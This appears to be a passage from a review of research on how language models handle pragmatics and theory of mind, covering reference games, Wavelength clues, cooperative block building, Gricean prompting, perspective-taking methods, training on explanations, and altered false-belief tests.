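People's answers also depend on the format. Tsvilodub and colleagues point to experiments in which different ways of asking about the same sentence produced different patterns of interpretation. So researchers comparing people and models should at least give both the same items, instructions and answer format, and score their answers by the same rule. The comparison of telephone calls in the previous section did not meet the last two conditions.

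Even careful studies test people and models slightly differently. Hu, Floyd and colleagues gave both nearly the same instructions, but they told people to answer as quickly as possible and replaced that instruction with a list of the option numbers for models. If hurrying lowered people's scores by a few points, the comparison overstates how well the models did relative to people.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend measuring how people do on every version of a test instead of assuming they would get everything right. Their example is altered false-belief stories, on which people also made more mistakes. They also recommend control items that have the same format but don't require the ability being tested. For Barb's remark, a control could keep the numbered list and ask what she literally said. If a model gets that wrong, its failure on the real question is weak evidence about how it handles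 implicature.

A test also needs more than one wording, since Qian and colleagues found that several prompts generally gave more informative results than one. This is easy with models but harder with people, who remember items they have already seen, so each version has to go to different people.

The right format also depends on why someone wants the score. A scientist who asks whether a small model has learned anything about irony should remove every difficulty from the test that has nothing to do with irony. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will take a customer's hint should test the chatbot's replies, because customers won't give it a numbered list of meanings to choose from.

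## Can models speak and cooperate when each partner knows different things?

A listener infers what the speaker knew and wanted from her words, while a speaker has to choose words that will make sense to someone who doesn't know what she knows. If she wants a friend to fetch one desk from a room full of furniture, she has to consider which other pieces he might confuse it with. Researchers have tested models as speakers in small games, where a guess or a finished structure shows whether the listener understood.

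### Which desk?

In *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, Jian and Siddharth (2024) used a reference game, in which a speaker describes one object so that a listener can pick it out. Each of their 2,940 games had seven pieces of furniture that differed in size, colour, type and orientation. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3 8B assigned to possible descriptions with the scores from an RSA speaker model, which gives higher scores to short descriptions that lead a literal listener to the right object.

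Suppose a room contains a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair, and the speaker means the red desk. The RSA score is proportional to the chance that a literal listener picks the right object, divided by the length of the description. If each feature counts as one unit of length, the values are:

| Description | Chance that a literal listener picks the red desk | Length | Value |
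| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The red one" | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "The red desk" | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| "The small red desk" | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| "The yellow one" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Llama's probabilities had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the RSA scores. The two agreed better on the order of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.61 or 0.74, depending on how the researchers decided which descriptions were true. Much of this agreement probably comes from false descriptions, such as "the yellow one", which both ranked low. Among descriptions that Llama produced itself, the rank correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.50. Llama also tended to prefer descriptions that listed every feature, although the prompt asked for as few words as possible.

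Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that the model is a good pragmatic speaker. But they compared it with a formula rather than with people, who also often mention colours unnecessarily. The formula rates "the red one" as highly as "the red desk", even though "the red one" leaves a literal listener with two candidates. "The small red desk" is wordy but unambiguous, so Llama's preference is better evidence of wordiness than of a failure to consider the listener. The result also comes from a single small model.

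### A clue for "fairly cold"

The party game Wavelength has a more direct measure of success. The speaker sees a number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and gives a short clue. The listener guesses the number. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the game into a test with 50 pairs of opposites, two target numbers for each pair, and clues and guesses from 708 people. For 70 on the hot–cold scale, the best human clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.

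As listeners, the largest models were about as accurate as people, and the best model's guesses in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But when forty people spread their guesses over a range, a model often put nearly all its probability on one or two numbers.

The researchers tried several ways of getting clues from the models. A model could give a clue directly or reason first. In a third method, based on RSA, it came up with 32 clues and then took the part of the listener to check them. With $u$ as the clue and $s$ as the target number, the chance of choosing a clue was

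$$P(u \mid s) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s)\,P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid u)$$

The first factor is how readily the model produces the clue, and the second is how likely the same model is to guess the target from that clue. The table shows the average distance between listeners' guesses and the target for clues from Qwen3 32B and from people.

| Listener | Direct | Reasoning | Direct, with check | Reasoning, with check | Human clues |
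| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Checking the clues helped every kind of listener, so the model had information about how listeners would react that it didn't use when it gave a clue directly. Checking helped most when Qwen was the listener, which makes sense because Qwen was also the listener consulted during checking. The checked clues worked better than human clues for Qwen, but people still understood the human clues better. For a target of 60 on a scale from "short" to "long", Qwen's direct clue was "jeans", which people placed at 84. Both checked versions chose "novella", which people placed at 49. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", came within a point of the target.

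The human clues probably had an advantage, because the researchers collected several for each problem and selected the one that other people understood best. The test also doesn't capture how Wavelength players learn how their partner thinks over several rounds, because each clue went to a stranger.

### Better judges than speakers?

Qwen's skill as a listener didn't fully carry over to its clues. Sieker and Zarrieß, in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, looked for the same gap in 14 models by having them both judge and produce language on the same items. They used three tasks:

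- **False assumptions.** Asked how old the current king of France is, a good speaker points out that there isn't one. The judge sees a reply and decides whether it accepts or rejects the false assumption.
- **Choice of determiner.** People say "the sun", not "a sun", because there is only one. The speaker picks the missing word from two options, and the judge decides whether a completed sentence is appropriate.
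- **Deduction.** The speaker fills in a missing colour so that a conclusion follows from some statements. The judge decides whether a completed conclusion follows.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for judging and then for producing. Only three of the models had human ratings of their replies about false assumptions. Of the two sets of questions about false assumptions, the table shows the easier one for GPT-4o.

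| Model | False assumptions | Determiners | Deduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 33 / 2 | 96 / 60 | 56 / 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 / 16 | 32 / 45 | 51 / 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | | 98 / 42 | 54 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | 78 / 84 | 92 / 67 | 47 / 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | | 99 / 97 | 41 / 69 |
| GPT-5 | | 86 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 82 / 100 | 5 / 32 |

Many of the open models, which had between 7 and about 47 billion parameters, did much better as judges. The gap was mostly small or reversed in the newer commercial models. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the gap didn't shrink steadily as models in a family got larger. On determiners, OLMo 2 was 29 points worse as a judge at 7 billion parameters, 71 points better at 13 billion, and 19 points better at 32 billion. Trouble with the answer format also affected some scores. Qwen3 14B scored zero on deduction because the researchers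 couldn't read any of its answers, and they could read only about one in twenty of Claude's judgements on that task.

In two of the tasks, judging was also easier than speaking for reasons that have little to do with pragmatics. In the deduction task, a judge can get about half the answers right by guessing "true" or "false", but a speaker has to find a suitable colour. Llama's 51 per cent as a judge is therefore not evidence of skill. In the task about false assumptions, the prompt told the judge which assumption was false, while the speaker had to notice it without help. Mistral's 33 per cent is also no better than choosing at random among the three labels.

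The determiner task is a fairer comparison because both roles have two options. Many models wrote "a" almost regardless of the context, so they did very well when "a" was right and often no better than chance when "the" was right. Most could still identify "a" as wrong when given the finished sentence, so a bias toward writing "a" seems to have overridden their ability to identify the wrong word.

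### Three directors and a builder

In the tasks described so far, one player had the answer and the other had to recover it. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a block-building task in which no player has the whole answer. Three models act as directors, each with a private view of one outer wall of the target structure, and a fourth acts as the builder. The structure stands on a three-by-three grid and is up to three layers high. In each turn the directors give instructions, and the builder places or removes one block or asks for clarification. Everyone can see what has been built.

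A director can mislead the builder here even while describing its own view accurately. A large block covers two squares, but it looks like a small block to a director who sees only its end. To give a useful instruction, the director has to remember that the block may look different from another side.

Each game lasted 20 turns. Some began with an empty board and others with one or two layers or one wall already built. On average, about 30 per cent of the structure was complete at the start. The researchers first removed the differences in knowledge. They let a single builder see all three walls, then brought the directors back and let everyone see everything.

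| Who knew what | GPT-4.1-mini: complete at the end | Gain | GPT-5.4-mini: complete at the end | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One builder, who saw everything | 92.2% | +62.4 | 93.4% | +63.5 |
| Directors and builder saw everything | 39.9% | +10.1 | 45.9% | +16.1 |
| Each director saw one wall | About 36% | +5.8 | About 36% | +6.5 |

Gains are in percentage points. For the last row, the study reports only gains, so the final figures are estimates based on the average starting point. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, did no better than GPT-5.4-mini in the first two conditions.

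Most of the loss, a drop from 92 to 40 per cent, came before the researchers hid any information. They attribute it to the noisy exchange of instructions, but the single builder also had help from a program that used the finished structure to offer it three correct moves at every step. Choosing from such a list takes little planning, so the drop can't measure the effect of communication alone.

The comparison between shared and private views is cleaner, and it shows a smaller effect. With private views, GPT-5.4-mini's gain was almost 10 points lower, which is large compared with the uncertainty in the two averages. GPT-4.1-mini's gain was about 4 points lower, which could easily be chance.

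### Literal and pragmatic builders

The researchers then varied the builder's instructions. A literal builder had to take each message at face value, while a pragmatic builder had to consider which director was most informative and whether any message was misleading, off topic or unclear. In some games the builder also had a tool that interpreted each instruction and estimated how far the resulting move would advance the structure. The table shows the gain in completion with the tool and then without it.

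| Directors | Builder | No special instructions | Literal | Pragmatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 / 1.4 | 6.4 / 2.3 | 8.7 / −0.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.9 / 5.4 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 8.4 / 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 6.5 / 3.6 | 7.8 / 3.9 | 8.3 / 2.5 |

With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, pragmatic instructions added about 3 points when the builder had the tool, which was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). They made no significant difference to the same builder when GPT-5.4-mini gave the directions. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini's directions were already clear enough for a literal listener. That would fit RSA, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for it. The advantage of pragmatic instructions also depended on the wording. In a check on only six structures with the tool, the pragmatic builder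 led 6.8 points to 4.5 under one rewording of the two instructions, but the literal builder led 9.3 to 4.8 under another.

The tool helped more consistently, but it estimated progress towards a structure that the builder couldn't see. It may therefore have supplied information that the builder couldn't have inferred by thinking about the directors.

### What stopped the building

VanderHoeven and colleagues sorted the directors' mistakes by Grice's maxims. They argue that a builder can't recover from a message that is false (Quality) or about something already settled (Relation), because no correct move matches it. A message that is too long or ambiguous (Quantity or Manner) still contains the right instruction, and a capable builder may find it. Let $U$ be the facts a message states, $D$ the facts in the director's view, and $M$ those the board doesn't yet show. They measure how much of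 a message a builder can recover as

$$\frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup M|}$$

This formula fits the task poorly. If each block counts as one fact and a wall is missing four blocks, a director who correctly describes one block scores only 1/4. Describing all four would score 1, even though the builder can place only one block per turn and might prefer to hear about just one.

The results support the argument more than they support the formula. Moves succeeded more often when the director got the colour, size and layer right. When the GPT-5.4-mini builder followed a director that kept giving instructions about a finished wall, 65 per cent of its moves succeeded, compared with 82 per cent when it followed another director. Putting two instructions in one message did almost no harm.

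Many of these mistakes don't involve the builder's mind. A director that names the wrong layer has misread its own view or the board, and one that proposes changing a finished wall hasn't compared the two. A model could make both mistakes while working alone. The researchers define them as pragmatic failures because the message is false or irrelevant, but under Grice's maxim of Quality, speakers should not say what they *believe* to be false.

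*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), which introduced the simulator, tried to separate these causes. It tested 15 models as directors and used GPT-4o-mini to grade each director's private reasoning about the blocks, its attention to what the others knew and had said, and whether the messages together were enough to find a correct move. Wrong layers were the most common cause of failed moves for nearly all models. The commercial models got better grades than the open ones for both spatial reasoning and attention to others, but finished with less progress (0.39 against 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1).

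The main reason seems to be that they kept asking for blocks to be removed. Directors that made good use of their own view found more apparent errors and asked for more removals. Three directors could each ask for a different block to be removed, and the turns ran out. Removals beyond what the board required accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in progress between models.

The weaker directors may also have done surprisingly well partly because the builder again had a list of up to five correct moves. Nearly all correct moves in the study were placements, so a vague director that left the builder to pick from the list could do better than a precise one that asked for a removal. This might help explain why Mistral 7B scored 0.63 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.29.

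Removals also did damage in the later study. In 200 games that VanderHoeven and colleagues ran to collect training data, teams that began with an empty board gained 28 percentage points on average, while teams that began with two finished layers lost 5 because they took apart work that was already correct. The researchers also gave the directors personalities, including a sceptic who questioned every claim and an assertive one who sometimes acted before the evidence justified it. They confirmed that the personalities varied the wording, as intended, but didn't report how much the same teams would have built without them.

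### Would more turns help?

People need many exchanges to do this task. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, filmed ten groups of four people building such structures from real blocks. Participants could point at blocks as well as talk. One group took almost an hour and failed. The others averaged seven minutes, 190 utterances and 33 moves by the builder. In one exchange, a builder and his directors spent half a minute working out whether a block was yellow or green before he removed a piece.

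Most of these groups would probably have struggled with a limit of 20 turns. But the single model with a list of correct moves nearly finished within it, so 20 turns are enough for a team that makes few mistakes. Mistakes matter more under the limit because a misplaced block takes one turn to place, another to remove and a third to replace.

Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PingEval*, tested whether models cooperate better when they have more turns to talk. Two copies of a model played games in which each had private information, such as a picture that the other had to identify. The researchers fixed the total amount of text the players could exchange and divided it into 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns didn't help in most games, and every model did worse with them in the picture games, even though players could have spread a two-turn conversation over sixteen. The models often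 stopped early. With 16 turns available in one picture game, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average, despite instructions to continue until it was sure.

People playing a similar picture game succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models, and used only about 60 words per picture. They had more pictures to choose from but no limit on turns, so the comparison is rough.

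The models sometimes failed these games because of poor strategy. In one game, the players could have worked out which of two chess positions came earlier by comparing how many pieces were left, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. In another, two players had to find the one person who appeared on both their lists. A program that proposed people at random did better over 16 turns than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking enabled.

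One conversation from that game contains a mistake that is harder to explain as poor planning. A player run by Gemini 2.5 Flash said that it knew two people whose star sign was Leo, one of whom worked at Tesla, and then asked whether its partner knew an Ethan who worked at Tesla. A listener would naturally assume that Ethan was the Leo who worked there, but he was a Cancer, and the player had moved on to a different person without saying so. Everything the player said was true, but a speaker who had considered how the partner would understand the question would have worded it differently.

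## Does telling a model to think about the speaker help?

When a model gets confused, as in the question about Ethan, an obvious remedy is to tell it to think about the other person. Researchers have tried several versions of this, from putting a summary of Grice's theory in the prompt to training models on explanations of what speakers meant. If scores then rise, the model may already have had a skill that the plain test missed, or the prompt may have supplied some of the reasoning.

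### Grice in the prompt

*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* tested six models from 2024 on the PragMega items for deceit, indirect speech, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor. One prompt asked only for the answer, and another asked the model to think step by step first. A third summarised Grice's cooperative principle and maxims and told the model to reason in line with them. A fourth did the same with relevance theory, in which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argue that listeners look for the interpretation that gives them the most information for the least effort.

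Plain step-by-step prompting barely helped, except with GPT-4o. Including a summary of Grice's theory in the prompt raised every model's score by 4.8 to 10.2 percentage points over step-by-step prompting. A summary of relevance theory added 1.2 to 9.2 points.

The researchers then tried other theories to check whether any learned-sounding instruction would have worked. Some, such as graph theory, had nothing to do with the task. Others were invented, including "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", in which anything said within 50 centimetres of the listener is a command, and "Majoritarian Consensus Pragmatics", in which an expression means whatever most people take it to mean.

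| Prompt | GPT-4o | phi-4 | Average of six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 84% | 78% | 71% |
| Step by step | 88% | 78% | 71% |
| Make a plan, then carry it out | 87% | 79% | 71% |
| Grice, with summary | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| Relevance theory, with summary | 94% | 87% | 77% |
| Grice, name only | 90% | 80% | 73% |
| Graph theory, name only | 84% | 73% | 67% |
| Distance theory, name only | 90% | 80% | 72% |
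| Distance theory, with summary | 87% | 68% | 68% |
| Majoritarian theory, with summary | 87% | 81% | 72% |

Naming an unrelated theory lowered every model's score below its step-by-step result, so an impressive name isn't enough. But naming the invented distance theory worked about as well as naming Grice, perhaps because its name contains the word "pragmatic", which may have been enough to suggest that the literal answer was wrong. These small differences are also uncertain because the study's 520 items appear, from the numbers per task, to be about 104 stories, each with its options in five orders. One percentage point is therefore roughly one story.

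The summaries had a clearer effect. Adding the details of the distance theory lowered phi-4's score by about 13 points, while adding the details of Grice's theory raised it by 8, so the model was evidently using the content of the summaries.

The summary of Grice contains no facts about any story, so a model that answers correctly after reading it must already be able to work out that a father with two fighting children isn't enjoying the drive. The summary does tell the model when to look for a hidden meaning. If a remark seems to break a maxim, the speaker "must mean something more or different than the literal meaning". This advice suits the test, because the right answer was never the literal one. Unlike the irony test by Strachan and colleagues, this test included no sincere remarks, so nobody knows whether the same prompt would make a model read sarcasm into the words of a father who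 really is enjoying the drive.

The results for separate tasks fit this explanation. Irony scores rose in all six models, by 6 to 23 points over step-by-step prompting. Scores on flouted maxims, the task closest to the content of the summary, rose by 11 points in GPT-4o but by only one in the smaller Qwen2.5 model. Two of the small models got worse at deceit. The researchers say they haven't established why the method works. GPT-4o's score of 94 per cent is higher than the human average from 2022, but those participants received no instruction on Grice.

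### Filtering the story

Another approach makes the model work out what someone knows before it answers a question about them. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, split the task into two prompts:

1. The model reads the whole story and lists the events that the character knows about.
2. The model reads only those events and answers the question.

If Sally was out of the room when Anne moved the sandwich, the first step should cut that event from the story. The model then only has to identify where the sandwich is in the shortened story.

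The researchers tested this on two sets of false-belief stories, ToMi and BigToM. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on the false-belief questions. Guessing would get half right, though a model could score lower by declining to answer.

| Method | ToMi | BigToM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 67% | 41% |
| Step by step | 34% | 56% |
| Filter, then answer | 81% | 71% |
| Filter and answer in a single prompt | 59% | 51% |
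| Reason, then answer, in two prompts | 32% | 37% |
| Filter after three solved examples, then answer | 86% | 91% |
| People filter, model answers | 96% | 96% |

GPT-4 scored 26 per cent on ToMi when it answered directly, 74 per cent with step-by-step prompting and 88 per cent with filtering. On BigToM, which other researchers had created with GPT-4's help, it scored 89 per cent when it answered directly and gained only three points with filtering.

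Using two prompts was not enough by itself, since GPT-3.5 did much worse when the first prompt asked for general reasoning. Filtering in a single prompt didn't work well either, perhaps because the model could still see where the object really was. Wilf and colleagues conclude that models are better at theory of mind than their results with a single prompt suggest. That is fair when the model does its own filtering, because it has to work out who saw what, although the prompt still instructs it to focus on what the character knows. When people do the filtering, they do the part that requires theory of mind, and the model only has to do reading comprehension.

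The study measured these gains on false-belief questions and didn't test whether filtering helps a model interpret a remark. Filtering might help with the broken heater. If Jonathan was away when it broke, filtering would remove the breakdown from his version of events, and "it's cold" would sound like a request to turn the heater on. Filtering would help less with Laura's letters, because the story doesn't say what she found in them. It wouldn't help with the father in the car, because he knows everything the reader knows.

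Wilf and colleagues saw a similar problem when they looked informally at 30 questions about everyday situations. In one, a blogger wonders why a love interest hasn't replied to a message. There was nothing to filter out, so GPT-3.5 had to infer the love interest's point of view. It correctly suggested that the love interest might have been busy with schoolwork. In other cases it made up a point of view that the text didn't support.

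### Starting the answer for the model

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, wanted a method that would also work when nobody has missed an event. They started the model's answer with the sentence "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", replacing "Sally" with the relevant character's name, and let the model continue. This technique, called prefilling, differs from an instruction because the model treats the sentence as something it has already written.

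The method was tested on the conversations in ToMATO and the stories in ToMBench. Each question is about what a character believes, intends, wants, feels or knows, and has four answer options.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: conversations | Llama 3 8B: stories | Llama 3 70B: conversations | Llama 3 70B: stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 54.9% | 49.2% | 81.4% | 66.0% |
| "Shoes" sentence as an instruction | 51.6% | 46.0% | 82.7% | 67.6% |
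| Answer starts with "Let's think step-by-step" | 64.0% | 54.6% | 80.0% | 61.3% |
| Answer starts with "shoes" sentence | 67.5% | 59.2% | 83.1% | 68.0% |

The smaller model gained nearly 13 points on the conversations, but starting the answer with a general sentence about thinking step by step was enough to gain about 9. Taking the character's perspective added the other 3 or 4. The larger model gained about two points on each test. When given as an ordinary instruction, the same sentence made the smaller model worse and lowered GPT-4o mini's score on the stories by four points.

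The name also seemed to matter a great deal. Replacing it with "others" cut Llama 3 8B's score on the conversations from 63 to 29 per cent, and a slightly different wording cut it to 16. Guessing would get 25 per cent. Misjudging what people think wouldn't normally push a score that far below guessing, so the model may have rambled without giving a readable answer. If so, the full sentence may help partly by keeping a small model focused enough to answer readably.

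Shinoda and colleagues didn't separately measure how well models interpreted what somebody said. The best evidence on that comes from two experiments in earlier sections. In PILAPS, theory-of-mind prompts slightly raised average accuracy, though they didn't raise Gemini's. In the other experiment, an example about the speaker's goals helped models a little in interpreting exaggerated prices.

### Training on explanations

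Prompting leaves a model unchanged, but training can also target pragmatics directly. *Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shengguang Wu and colleagues compared two training methods in 2024 and found that preference tuning worked better than supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers, while in preference tuning it sees a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the good one.

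Sravanthi and colleagues used both methods but added explanations to the answers. They worked mainly with yes-or-no questions that had indirect replies. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for each correct reading. When they asked it to justify the wrong reading, it still wrote explanations supporting the correct one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates for bad explanations, such as claims that the reply was irrelevant.

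For preference tuning, let $x$ be the prompt, $G_W$ the good answer with its explanation and $G_L$ the bad one. Training tries to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\psi(G_W)-\psi(G_L)]\big), \qquad \psi(G)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(G\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(G\mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers grows. A model can widen the gap by making the bad answer less likely without making the good one more likely, which may be why explanations helped less with this loss than in supervised fine-tuning.

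The table gives average F1 scores, which resemble accuracy but give "yes" and "no" equal weight.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned, answers only | Fine-tuned, with explanations | Preference, answers only | Preference, with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 | 45 | 82 | 68 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71 | 71 | 78 | 81 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 82 | 93 | 89 | 84 |

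After training, the best of these small models, with 2 billion parameters, scored 93, the same as Llama 3.1 70B without that training, at least on questions like those in the small model's training data.

Sravanthi and colleagues also tested Gemma on tasks it wasn't trained on, and report that training with explanations raised its scores by an average of 16 points over training on answers alone. Much of this difference is due to the answers-only versions doing badly. On questions about what a word refers to, fine-tuning on answers alone cut Gemma's score from 16 to 4, probably because it trained the model to reply in the wrong format. Training with explanations raised the score to 69. On two sets of figurative sentences, where Gemma already did reasonably well before fine-tuning, it gained less than two points. Gemma also improved from 61 to 76 on the old yes-or-no items of Ruis and colleagues,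 but its training data included many of the same questions with new replies.

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* compared 22 models at different stages of training and found that even base models were notably sensitive to pragmatic cues. Later training may mostly strengthen this existing sensitivity.

### Models trained to think first

Reasoning models, which think before answering without being told to, have had mixed results on theory of mind tests. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared them with similar models that answer directly, using three tests. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. On HiToM, whose questions involve up to four nested beliefs, OpenAI's o3 scored 84 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 69 per cent at its highest.

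Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes models fail, but some of the models may have run out of tokens. The researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens where they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where that limit would cut off an English text. Running out of tokens would also explain why Qwen3-8B improved from 48 to 71 per cent when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

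De Haan and colleagues found a more consistent benefit in reasoning models, which better handled changes to the wording and details of theory of mind tests, including the kinds of changes that had led GPT-3 to make mistakes. The researchers think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but haven't acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

Kou and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on pragmatics itself. They varied how much 47 reasoning models thought. The table shows how many percentage points thinking added to the rate at which models read "some" as "not all" and "or" as "not both", and to their accuracy on indirect answers. For GPT-5 and Claude, it compares the highest and lowest thinking settings.

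| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 (not significant) | +2.5 (not significant) |

Thinking made 30 of the 40 models with downloadable weights read "some" or "or" more literally. It made DeepSeek-V4 read them less literally, and Claude's result reversed when the researchers offered three options instead of "yes" and "no". A literal reading isn't necessarily a mistake. Thinking helped where the meaning depends on context, and it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 17.5 points on a second, larger set of indirect answers.

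Kou and colleagues cut off the models' reasoning at different points and made them answer, to see when the reading changed. Qwen3-8B gave the usual "not all" reading 36 per cent of the time before any reasoning, 52 per cent after 128 tokens and 1 per cent at the end. So the model could produce the usual reading, but further reasoning nearly eliminated it.

Earlier training also affects how often a model gives the "not all" reading. OLMo 3 gave it 76 per cent of the time as a base model but only 40 per cent after being trained to imitate written reasoning, even when it answered without reasoning first. Training a Qwen2.5 model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had the opposite effect, raising the rate from 41 to 86 per cent.

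Telling Qwen3-8B what the task required hardly helped it interpret "some" and "or". On questions about whether a sentence with one of these words was an adequate description, the instruction raised the model's rate of pragmatic answers from 1.2 to 3.5 per cent. Taking its answer after the first 128 tokens of reasoning raised the rate to 20.5 per cent. But the researchers' program recognised these questions by their standard wording, and people in conversation give no such cue when they use "some" to mean "not all".

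## Do models represent the speaker's mind when they interpret an utterance?

A model and a person can both interpret "I have to work" as a refusal but use different processes to do so. Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication. A program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as a pupil who has learned to multiply, but it doesn't calculate them. Whether the program is good enough depends on whether one wants correct products or the pupil's method.

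A claim that a model "has" theory of mind may be about its answers or about how it computes them. Hu and colleagues also distinguish a third, stronger claim, that the model computes its answers as people do and that this shared computation works like a theory. Such a theory describes how beliefs and wishes cause actions, and can also be used to infer beliefs and wishes from actions.

The RSA model describes listeners in this last way, but psychologists disagree about whether people always work like that. Some think people simulate another person's mind by asking what they would do in that person's position, while others think people read mental states directly from visible cues. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about language models comes from mixing up the claims. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in models shows that their answers match people's, while most of the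 evidence against it comes from altered tests meant to expose a different computation.

When Jonathan says that it's cold, a model might only have learned what such remarks usually mean. Or it might represent what Jonathan knows about the heater, using either parts that serve only for reasoning about minds or parts that also keep track of things without minds, such as files and photographs. Pan and Bergen thought that explicit representations of belief might be necessary, but they had only the models' answers as evidence. Other researchers have altered familiar tests or looked inside the models.

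### Altered false-belief stories

GPT-3 did poorly even at answering questions about what people think and want. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested it on the ToMi false-belief stories, with solved examples in the prompt. It correctly answered 90 to 100 per cent of the questions about where an object was or had been, but at most 60 per cent of those about where somebody thought it was, when guessing would get 50 per cent. On questions about everyday events, it scored 55 per cent, over 30 points below humans, and often confused the people involved. For example, after Aubrey had babysat Tracey's children for the summer, GPT-3 expected Tracey to want to save up for a vacation, though this would make more sense for Aubrey, who was earning the money.

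Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. Each change should have led to a different answer, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the original one.

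| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| Sam's bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
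| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The answers also depended on details that should not matter. When told that Sam is delighted to find the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58 to 36 per cent. In an earlier version of the experiment it favoured chocolate, apparently because the prompt contained an accidental double space.

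Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small products right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. He also argued that a later model could pass all of these tests and still lack theory of mind, because people judge others partly by what they know about how the behaviour came about. For example, people don't have to take a recorded "have a nice day" as a kind wish.

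A model can also fail a test for a narrower reason. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) tried to find the step at which GPT-4 went wrong by spelling out one more step of the reasoning at a time. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
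| --- | --- |
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 missed an everyday inference, that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. However, telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside made no difference, so a poor grasp of transparency was probably not the main problem. Inferring what someone knows from what they have looked at is part of understanding minds, and a listener must do this to interpret Laura's message about the letters she has looked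 at. By stating that Anna recognises the ice cream, the researchers supplied much of the inference that the test was supposed to measure.

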